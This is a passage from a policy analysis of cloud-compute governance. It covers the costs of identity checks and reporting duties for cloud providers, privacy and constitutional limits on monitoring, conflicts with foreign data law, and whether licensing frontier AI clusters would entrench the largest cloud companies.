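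Commerce guessed how many hours each task would take and multiplied them by average hourly wages, which it doubled to cover benefits and overhead. The doubled wages were $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer.

| Task | Assumption for each provider | Cost for each provider |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | 12 hours, once | $1,806 |
| Writing an identification program | 80 hours, once | $9,440 |
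| Checking new accounts | 100 to 1,000 accounts a year, 20 minutes each | $3,894 to $38,940 a year |
| Updating the program | One to three updates a year | $4,872 to $39,624 a year |
| Certifying it to Commerce | 13 to 29 hours a year | $1,729 to $3,617 a year |
| Teaching foreign resellers, if any | 130 hours, once | $15,730 |
| Reports on resellers and AI training | 28 to 80 hours a year | $4,084 to $11,000 a year |

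Under the high estimate, the average provider would pay about $93,000 a year. Account checks and program updates make up 84% of that estimate's total.

Some of these assumptions look too low. Commerce expected a report on a foreign training run to take 20 minutes on average, though the provider would have to describe the customer's owners, the planned run and the security of the finished model. The figures also cover only staff time and exclude software, outside verification services, lost sales and what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs.

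The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers had built their sign-up systems to collect payments and would have to redesign them to check identity documents. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. The estimate comes from a single opponent of the rule, but it covers a real expense that Commerce left out.

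The total cost depends even more on the number of accounts. If a large cloud company opened a million accounts for foreign customers a year, the checks would cost it $39 million, even at Commerce's figure of $39 each.

Commerce could not put a value on the rule's benefits. ITIF complained that the government had published little about the threat in the nearly ten years since it declared an emergency over foreign hacking, which made it hard to judge whether the rule was worth its cost. The benefits of overseeing frontier training are even harder to estimate, because they depend mostly on disasters that have not happened.

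### What banks spend, and what they get for it

To show that $39 was too low, the coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software. Banks took 31 to 210 days to review one customer and spent $500 to $4,500 on each review. Nearly all had 500 to 3,000 employees working on customer checks, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 checks a month. Even a bank with 500 such employees and 4,000 checks a month would average only eight checks per employee.

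These costs would be small for a frontier customer. At $2 per chip-hour, the start-up in the earlier examples would pay about $184 million to rent 40,000 H100s for 96 days. A $4,500 review would add less than 0.003% to the bill, and even a $1 million investigation would add about half a percent. A provider with 50 customers large enough to check would spend $225,000 a year on reviews at the highest price in the survey.

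Waiting could cost much more. The provider would lose about $1.9 million in rent for each day 40,000 chips sat idle, so a 31-day review could cost it nearly $60 million. It could avoid most of this loss by checking the start-up during contract negotiations or renting the chips to someone else in the meantime. A regulator that wants careful checks should therefore let providers begin them early and process its own paperwork quickly.

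Banks also have to report suspicious activity, and American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal year 2023. The 19 banks in a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. That figure understates their use, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. GAO found in 2020 that about 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in their investigations.

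Frontier training would produce far fewer reports than banking does. Epoch AI's projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 implies dozens of reports a year, so a small office could read every one and call the provider with questions. This depends on the law setting a clear threshold. If it instead required providers to report anything suspicious and punished them for missing something, they would have the same reason as banks to report too much.

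Some banks avoid the cost of checking risky customers by dropping them, a practice known as de-risking. Money-transfer companies, small foreign banks and charities that work in war zones have all lost accounts this way. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main reason. If a customer brings in little money, a bank may decide that a thorough review isn't worth the cost.

A cloud company has much more to lose by dropping a frontier developer, which might spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so the greater danger is that the provider will overlook warning signs. De-risking is more likely to affect mid-sized customers under a rule with a low threshold, such as the November 2026 license requirement. Suppose a Singapore start-up that is 20% owned by a Chinese investor wants to rent 1,000 H100s. The start-up may not be a covered customer, but an operator in Johor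 could find it easier to rent to someone else than to investigate who controls the company.

### India's customer records

India is a rougher comparison. In April 2022 its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud companies and VPN providers to record each customer's verified name, address and contact details, along with the customer's ownership and reason for wanting the service. The companies had to keep these records for at least five years after the customer left.

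ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark responded by removing their servers from India. They sell privacy, so the order conflicted with their main product, and they could still serve Indian customers from servers abroad. The large international cloud companies stayed. Little public evidence shows what compliance cost them or how often investigators used the records.

The Indian order had no compute threshold and covered people who rented a single small server. The VPN companies' departure supports the industry's warning that broad identity checks can drive some services out of a country, but it is weak evidence of how a provider with a multibillion-dollar data center would respond.

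### Monitoring, storage and secure sites

Storing technical data would be cheap. If a provider took nine readings a second from each of the start-up's 40,000 chips, as Rahman and Tajdari did on much smaller machines, a 96-day run would produce about 3 trillion readings. At four bytes each, the readings would take up 12 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive.

Personal data need more care because a thief could use a file of owners' names, addresses and payment details for fraud. Every extra year of storage therefore adds some risk for the customer. The 2024 proposal, which AGORA reproduces, would have required providers to protect the records, for example with encryption, and to limit access to employees who needed it.

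Monitoring also produces false alarms, since even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the customers it flags. If the provider only asks for an explanation, resolving a false alarm takes both sides a few hours. If it stops the start-up's run by mistake, someone has to pay the $1.9 million a day in rent, and the start-up may miss a product launch.

A license might require physical security measures like those in the AI Diffusion Rule, such as round-the-clock guards. Staffing one guard post at all hours takes about four or five full-time employees, a trivial expense at a site like Abilene. Defending model weights against state-backed hackers would cost far more. Developers already have reason to pay for some of that protection, because a thief who copied the weights would have their main product.

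### Liability for serving or refusing a customer

A provider can get into trouble by wrongly serving or refusing a customer. The 2024 rule set heavy penalties for failing to report a customer but none for wrongly turning one away, which would have encouraged providers to refuse doubtful cases.

A refused customer might sue for breach of contract if the provider had already agreed to supply the chips. Under the proposal, providers were to write procedures for "redress" when they could not verify someone, but each company would decide the details.

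The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for a safe harbor, a legal guarantee that a provider would not be punished if it followed specified steps. American law already protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report as suspicious. Congress could easily give cloud companies the same protection for reports made in good faith.

Shielding providers from liability is harder to justify when they refuse service than when they report a customer, because the customer loses much more by being cut off from chips than by being reported. If a regulator orders the refusal, the customer should be able to challenge the regulator, and the provider should not be liable for obeying. If the provider acts on its own suspicion, it should at least have to give reasons and reconsider quickly.

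The November 2026 rule already creates some of these problems. For example, an operator in Malaysia may have promised a Chinese customer the use of 1,000 H100s until 2028. If BIS denies the operator a license, it must either break that promise or risk losing access to new chips. Morrison Foerster advises data center operators to review their contracts as well as their customer checks.

Operators may also struggle to get advice in doubtful cases. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasizing export control enforcement and engaging less with industry. A company that cannot find out what a rule means has to pay lawyers for their best interpretation or turn the customer away.

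### Whether the duties spare small developers

One argument for regulating cloud companies is that they can handle the paperwork better than their customers can. The newsletter Interconnected made this case shortly before Biden's 2023 order, noting that the United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of clouds that matter for AI. Most of the largest already serve banks, so they know how to meet strict audit requirements. It argued that putting the duties on them would remove "a huge burden that few startups have the resources to bear."

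Record-keeping and reporting duties would mostly be a small burden on customers. A start-up that rents 200 chips would fall below any threshold meant for frontier training and might never notice the rule. One that rents 40,000 would have to answer questions about its owners and plans, but a company with $184 million to spend on chips can afford to comply.

The argument is weaker for reports based on suspicion. Interconnected also proposed that an unknown new customer who suddenly starts using AI chips should trigger an automatic report, because blacklisted companies hide behind new subsidiaries. Honest start-ups can also fit this description. Google's AI lab never would, so the government would receive reports about newcomers but none about the most capable developer on Google's own chips.

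Providers can also pass their costs on through higher prices. If the duties applied only above a high threshold, providers could charge the few large customers who cause the expense. Under a rule like the 2024 proposal, everyone who rents a server might pay a little more.

### When monitoring becomes a search

Customers would also lose some privacy, which raises constitutional questions in the United States. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) concludes that a government can probably demand data on how much compute a customer uses, but would face serious challenges if it made providers look inside the customer's files.

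The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally restrict a company that searches data for its own reasons, but a company can become a government agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Online companies must report such images when they find them, but federal law does not require them to search. Several appeals courts have therefore held that a company that chooses to scan its customers' files is not a government agent.

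Lu thinks a provider would likewise not have become a government agent under the 2024 cloud rule, because the rule required it to report training runs it knew about but not to scan for others. A law that made providers inspect training data would be different. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not publicly acknowledge inspecting the models their customers train, so they could hardly claim that they would have inspected the data without the law.

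Even then, an inspection would count as a search only if the customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Courts have not settled whether encrypting data in the cloud creates one. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that it does not, because encrypted text resembles a message in a foreign language, which the police may translate if they can. Lu instead compares encryption to a locked container, and points out that the Supreme Court has since given strong protection to data on mobile phones.

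The law is clearer on business records. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that callers had no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dialed, because the telephone company recorded those numbers in the ordinary course of business. Lu expects courts to treat usage logs and records of purchased compute the same way. The provider could therefore probably tell the government that the start-up had rented 40,000 chips for 96 days, but the training data would have much stronger protection.

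Appeals courts disagree on whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. One court that required no warrant relied on a finding that the software, which compared files with known illegal images, was sufficiently reliable. Guessing from power use whether a customer is training a model is much less exact. A regulator that received a flag based on such a guess would face less legal risk if it questioned the customer or obtained a warrant before reading any data.

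Providers might ask customers to consent in their contracts, but courts are also divided on whether such consent gives up privacy rights. Some have held that accepting a company's terms of service does, while others doubt it, partly because few people read the terms. This doubt seems weaker for a start-up whose lawyers negotiated a contract for 40,000 chips. But a customer that must consent to get any large cluster may argue that it had no real choice.

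### Encryption and compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. But courts let the government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the duty is not too burdensome. Lu thinks a requirement to report that a training run took place, when it happened, and how much compute it used would pass this test.

A provider might find it hard to report whether a model could help hackers, because it would have to judge something it cannot see. A simple numerical threshold would have mostly removed this defect from the 2024 rule.

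An order to break encryption would meet stronger resistance. The three largest cloud companies let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, which hides data from the provider even while it is in use. To inspect a customer's model, a provider might have to build a backdoor, a deliberate way around this protection. In 2016, the FBI similarly sought software from Apple to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The agency got into the phone by other means before the courts resolved whether the Constitution allowed such an order.

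Lu argues that an order to build a backdoor would compel speech, because programmers express ideas in code and a backdoor would contradict the companies' promises about privacy. Other scholars reply that code that only makes a machine work is not speech, and courts have not drawn a clear line. Lu also argues, more practically, that a backdoor would expose all customers' data to find the few who are training dangerous models, and that those few could add their own encryption or split up their work.

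### Why billing data and high thresholds help

These objections barely weaken the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, which relies on identity checks and billing data. Encryption does not hide how many chips a customer rents, so the provider would not need a backdoor to count them. A threshold of 10^26 operations would also exempt nearly all cloud customers.

Protecting this privacy leaves regulators with less information. Lu acknowledges that compute governance becomes less useful as that happens, because the easiest data to collect are not the most closely related to danger. Billing records do not show what data the start-up used or whether it tested its model for safety, so a regulator would have to learn this from the start-up itself.

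The threshold also has to stay high, because a low one would require more people to disclose their finances, including many who rent chips for ordinary business. Under the November 2026 rule, which begins at about 750 H100s, operators are expected to investigate the ownership of customers far too small for frontier training.

### Conflicts with foreign data-protection law

A provider that obeys American rules may break the law elsewhere. If the start-up is Norwegian, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects its owners, because Norway applies it too. The GDPR requires a legal ground for processing personal data, and a duty under American law is not enough by itself. The provider would need another ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the owner's privacy. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, and fines can reach 4% of a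 company's worldwide revenue.

Data retention rules can also conflict. India's order and the American proposals set minimum periods of two to seven years, but under the GDPR a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs it, so a provider might have to justify a longer period to a European regulator.

The conflict mainly concerns the owners' personal details, not the start-up's name or chip use. Governments could agree to let a Norwegian authority check the owners and confirm the result to Commerce. Without an agreement, the provider could keep the owners' details in Norway and report only the company, but Commerce would find it harder to notice when two customers had the same owner.

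## Whether licensing would entrench the largest cloud companies

A license meant to restrain powerful AI companies could protect them from competition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers, build their own models and have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. An operator license would make these companies responsible for checking customers who compete with them. It would also burden the smaller providers those customers might otherwise use.

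### How a license could favor incumbents

Critics can point to several distinct effects:

- **Fixed costs.** Every licensed provider needs security staff, auditors and lawyers, and a small provider needs almost as many as a large one.
- **Delay.** A new provider earns nothing from its chips until the regulator approves it, while established companies keep operating.
- **Tailored rules.** Regulators learn what is feasible from the largest companies, so the requirements may match systems those companies already have.
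- **Sight of rivals' plans.** A developer would have to tell its provider how large a model it intends to train, and when.
- **Power to refuse.** A provider could turn away a competitor and cite its legal duties as the reason.

The case that licensing would entrench the largest cloud companies is strongest when these effects combine. Costs, delay and ill-fitting rules would leave fewer independent providers. An AI start-up would then depend more on a company like Google, which would know the start-up's plans and have a lawful-sounding excuse for denying it chips.

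### Costs and delay for a new provider

As a hypothetical example, suppose that security, audits and legal work cost every licensed provider $20 million a year.

| Hypothetical provider | Yearly revenue | $20 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Small cloud | $200 million | 10% |
| Owner of 40,000 H100s, all rented out at $2 an hour | $700 million | 2.9% |
| Very large cloud | $100 billion | 0.02% |

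The small cloud would give up 10% of its revenue, a share 500 times as large as the very large cloud's. That 10% could be more than the small cloud's entire profit.

But the small cloud probably couldn't host a frontier training run. At $2 per chip-hour, revenue of $200 million corresponds to about 11,000 H100s in constant use. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, those chips would need 11 months to reach 10^26 operations, longer than Epoch AI considers worthwhile. If only clusters that could finish such a run in a few months needed a license, this provider would be exempt. The smallest companies that needed one would be closer in size to the owner of 40,000 chips, for which the cost is noticeable but bearable.

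A low threshold would change the result. A provider with 750 H100s, the level at which the November 2026 rule on Chinese customers starts to apply, would earn about $13 million a year, less than the hypothetical license would cost.

Waiting for a license could be more expensive than complying with it. If 40,000 chips sat idle for six months, their owner would lose about $350 million in rent, or 17 times the yearly compliance cost in the example. A new provider that borrowed to buy the chips would also be paying interest, whereas an established company might open a new cluster under the license it already held. The new provider could avoid much of this loss by applying during construction, if the regulator accepted applications for unfinished sites.

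### Who would help write the rules

Microsoft's blueprint shows how incumbents could shape the licensing requirements. Smith wrote that Microsoft and other leading developers would need to share their specialized knowledge so that governments could decide which models to regulate. He also promised to help define the requirements for a license to develop or deploy those models. Officials need this expertise, and the offer is not evidence that Microsoft wanted to exclude anyone. But a provider with 200 employees can rarely spare an engineer to advise a regulator for months.

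The security standards in the AI Diffusion Rule would have had a similar effect without any lobbying. BIS based them on FedRAMP High, which the largest American clouds already met for some of their services. A specialist AI cloud that had never served a federal agency would have had to start the compliance work from scratch.

### Why the effect might be small

Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have a limited effect on competition. It would cover only providers with very large AI clusters and customers whose jobs cost at least tens of millions of dollars. But they leave detailed analysis to others, and later warn that more regulation could keep out smaller companies and intensify "power concentration among hyperscalers." The two statements are compatible if the threshold stays high.

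The small number of covered companies is only partly reassuring, because a rule that applies to seven providers can still harm competition by deterring an eighth. In a market this small, one more independent provider could make a real difference to an AI start-up.

Microsoft responded to the concern about entrenchment by saying that developers could build their own licensed data centers or choose among several licensed vendors. Few start-ups could afford to build a data center for frontier training, so Microsoft's argument depends on whether new cloud providers can still enter the market.

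### Whether new providers are gaining ground

Recent market data show that they can, at least without a license. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports estimates by Synergy Research Group, a firm that tracks what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure:

| Company | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
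| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose from 61% in late 2023 to 63% in late 2025. The figures for 2026 add up to 61%, roughly the same as in late 2023, although rounding makes a change this small uncertain. The whole market grew by 55% in a year, to $168 billion a quarter, while sales by companies outside the top three grew by about 65%.

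CoreWeave is the clearest case of successful entry. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that it grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly cloud revenue within two years, mostly by renting out AI chips. By the third quarter of 2026 it had about 2% of the market, which implies quarterly sales of roughly $3.4 billion. At that rate, the hypothetical $20 million license would cost it about 0.15% of a year's revenue.

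Two of the other newcomers, SpaceX (3%) and Anthropic (2%), add less competition than you would expect from their market shares. Both develop AI models, so a start-up that rented from SpaceX would again be renting from a competitor. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips from other companies, so it adds little independent supply.

Five companies own 71% of AI chips by computing capacity, so chip ownership also looks more concentrated than cloud sales. The two measures are consistent because the largest owners use many of their chips for their own products. Chip ownership is the more relevant measure for a license aimed at frontier training.

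CoreWeave's rise shows that companies can enter the market despite high capital costs, but it is little evidence of how a license would affect entry, since CoreWeave never needed one. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. Even a modest new cost or a few months' delay could matter to such a company.

### What competition authorities have found

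Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that competition in cloud services was already working badly without licensing. In its final decision, *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the CMA estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each supplied 30–40% of infrastructure services in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google supplied 5–10%. Amazon and Microsoft had both earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years.

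The CMA found that newcomers face two main obstacles. First, they must invest heavily in data centers, networks and servers, and cannot recover most of that money if they fail. Second, larger companies have lower average costs. A license would add to these barriers, but its cost would be small compared with the price of a large cluster. The two leaders could pay for compliance out of their high returns, but a new rival would have to pay for it while still losing money.

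The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud providers in a year, partly because clouds differ technically and providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out. An ordinary business would therefore be hit hard if its provider refused to serve it. The finding applies less well to frontier developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several companies. The CMA treated AI chips as a separate product used by few customers, and found that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the wider cloud market.

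The investigation also found evidence that a company can use one product to disadvantage its rivals in another market. Amazon and Google need Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, for some of their cloud customers. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged them more for it than it charged its own cloud customers, and that its licensing practices were reducing competition. It is therefore reasonable to fear that a cloud company might use control over chips in a similar way, though setting software prices differs from refusing access to chips, which a regulator can review.

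As Heim and colleagues note, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI partnerships in January 2024. A year later, its staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights such as a share of revenue and some degree of consultation, control or exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their partner's cloud services. They warned that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power, raise the cost of switching cloud providers and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information.

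The staff described possible harms but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The report suggests that cloud companies can already learn a partner's secrets through contracts, without any licensing rule. Licensing would let them learn some of the same kinds of information about developers who had never agreed to a partnership.

### Entry under similar rules

No country has licensed the operators of frontier clusters, so evidence about entry has to come from other programs.

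FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US government agencies, is one of the closest comparisons. A provider normally has to pass an independent security assessment, and for years it also needed a federal agency to sponsor it. In 2024, GAO reported cost estimates of tens of thousands to millions of dollars per authorization and found that some providers had difficulty finding a sponsor. A newcomer could therefore need a government customer before it could get the approval required to win one. In 2025, the program began testing a faster route that requires no sponsor. FedRAMP's history supports worries about delay more than about cost, because a few million dollars is trivial for a company that can afford 40,000 chips. However, that history doesn't show how many providers gave up, and a company without FedRAMP approval can still sell to everyone outside the federal government.

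A bank charter is similar to an operator license because a company can't open a bank without one. After the 2008 financial crisis, the number of new American banks fell from more than 100 a year to almost none, and many people blamed new regulation. The Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened even without new regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. Demand for AI chips is booming, so a license might deter fewer companies than the drop in new banks alone would suggest.

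The GDPR imposes compliance costs on companies of all sizes, though it doesn't require a license. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors just after enforcement began in 2018. Websites tended to keep the biggest vendors, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the overall change disappeared by the end of that year, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinized most. The websites seem to have helped cause this shift by choosing the vendors they considered safest. AI developers might likewise prefer a cloud provider that was certain to keep its license.

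### Whom the export rules favored

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 favored large companies. It let a company with universal authorization place at most 7% of its chips in any one country outside the partner group, so companies that owned more chips could place more in each country. A company with 100,000 H100s could have placed only 7,000 in India, too few for a frontier training run.

The rule also favored companies from certain countries. A Japanese or Norwegian provider could apply for universal authorization on the same terms as Microsoft, but an Indian one could not.

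Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule even though it might have given them an advantage over foreign competitors, evidently because they cared more about its limits on their own growth abroad. A company may oppose a rule that would strengthen its position in the market.

The November 2026 rule favors American companies of any size. Its license requirement for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries excludes recipients headquartered in the US, and Morrison Foerster mentions no minimum size for the exclusion. A small American AI cloud in Malaysia gets the same exclusion as Amazon, while even a much larger Malaysian or Japanese company there has to wait for a license.

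The biggest American cloud companies will probably benefit most, since they are best placed to build in all five countries. How much they gain will depend on how long BIS takes to process their competitors' applications, and two weeks after the rule took effect, there was no record of processing times yet. Neither rule shows how a purely domestic license would affect competition between Amazon and CoreWeave, because both companies are American.

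### Remedies for small and new providers

Tiered duties would address the fixed costs of compliance, which weigh most on smaller providers. A provider with a few thousand chips might have no duties, one with 20,000 might have to check its largest customers and keep records, and only operators of frontier clusters would need a full license with audits. Regulators should set the tiers by computing capacity rather than revenue, since a new company can own a dangerous amount of hardware before it earns much. Gradual tiers would also give a growing provider less reason to stay just below a cutoff.

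Shared identity-checking services could lower costs a little further. An accredited company would check a start-up and its owners once, and every provider could rely on the result. But identity checks are a minor expense for frontier customers, so sharing them would barely reduce the $20 million in the example. Start-ups might benefit more from being able to change providers without a new review and from not having to give their owners' personal details to a competitor. However, if the service made a mistake, every provider would repeat it.

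Neither measure would shorten the wait for a license. A law could shorten it by setting a deadline for decisions and allowing provisional licenses. A new provider with a provisional license might serve only customers the regulator had already approved, which would let it earn money at little risk.

To keep large companies from tailoring the rules to themselves, regulators could specify the result they want, such as protection against a certain kind of attacker, and let each provider choose how to achieve it. Heim and colleagues suggest that a standards agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology help develop open-source verification tools. Smaller providers could then use the same tools as Microsoft without building them.

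### Remedies for AI developers

Separating compliance staff from sales staff would address the misuse of rivals' plans. Employees who review a training run could not share what they learn with salespeople or, more importantly, with the provider's own AI lab. App stores offer a recent model, since Apple and Google review other companies' apps before release and also sell their own. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* describes commitments, due to take effect in April 2026, to protect the data collected during app review and not use it unfairly.

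A wall between a provider's cloud business and its AI lab is hard to police, because an outsider can rarely prove that the lab changed its plans after hearing about a competitor's. Sales staff would also still know how many chips each customer rents. It would be better to give the provider less information. The developer could send its training plan directly to the regulator, and the provider would receive only a permit number and the approved amount of compute. The provider could still compare that amount with its billing data.

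Information sharing between providers needs similar care. Providers may have to compare records to catch a customer who splits a training run among them. If a regulator or an independent body compared the records instead, Google would not learn how many chips Anthropic rents from Amazon.

The appeals process that Heim and colleagues recommend would address wrongful refusal, but it would have to be fast. A start-up that won its appeal after three months could have lost about as much time as its 96-day training run would take. Providers should also have to report every refusal to the regulator, with reasons, so that officials could notice if a provider kept rejecting its own competitors.

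Non-discrimination rules would go further by preventing a provider from treating rivals worse than other customers or its own lab. Heim and colleagues note that many industries restrict how a platform's owner may operate on it, and suggest a similar approach for cloud computing. They would also consider using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships between providers and developers.

A rule that cloud providers must treat their own labs and their customers alike would be easy to apply to safety checks, since a provider could ask both the same questions. It would be much harder to apply to the supply of chips. When chips are scarce, Google can truthfully tell a start-up that it has none to spare because it has reserved them for its own models. To prevent this, a regulator would have to decide how Google divides its capacity, a far greater power than licensing requires.

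Ordinary competition law would probably work too slowly to make up for a badly designed license. After its July 2025 decision, the CMA could have opened investigations to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status," which would let it impose specific rules on them. In March 2026 it instead accepted voluntary steps on egress fees and on making their clouds work together. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* describes this choice as typical of the CMA's recent preference for negotiated outcomes. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that in October the CMA wanted further action and was keeping a full investigation under review. In late November it was still gathering evidence on some technical barriers, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). A start-up that a provider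 had wrongly refused could not wait that long, so lawmakers would need to include deadlines, appeals and limits on the use of customers' data in the license from the start.
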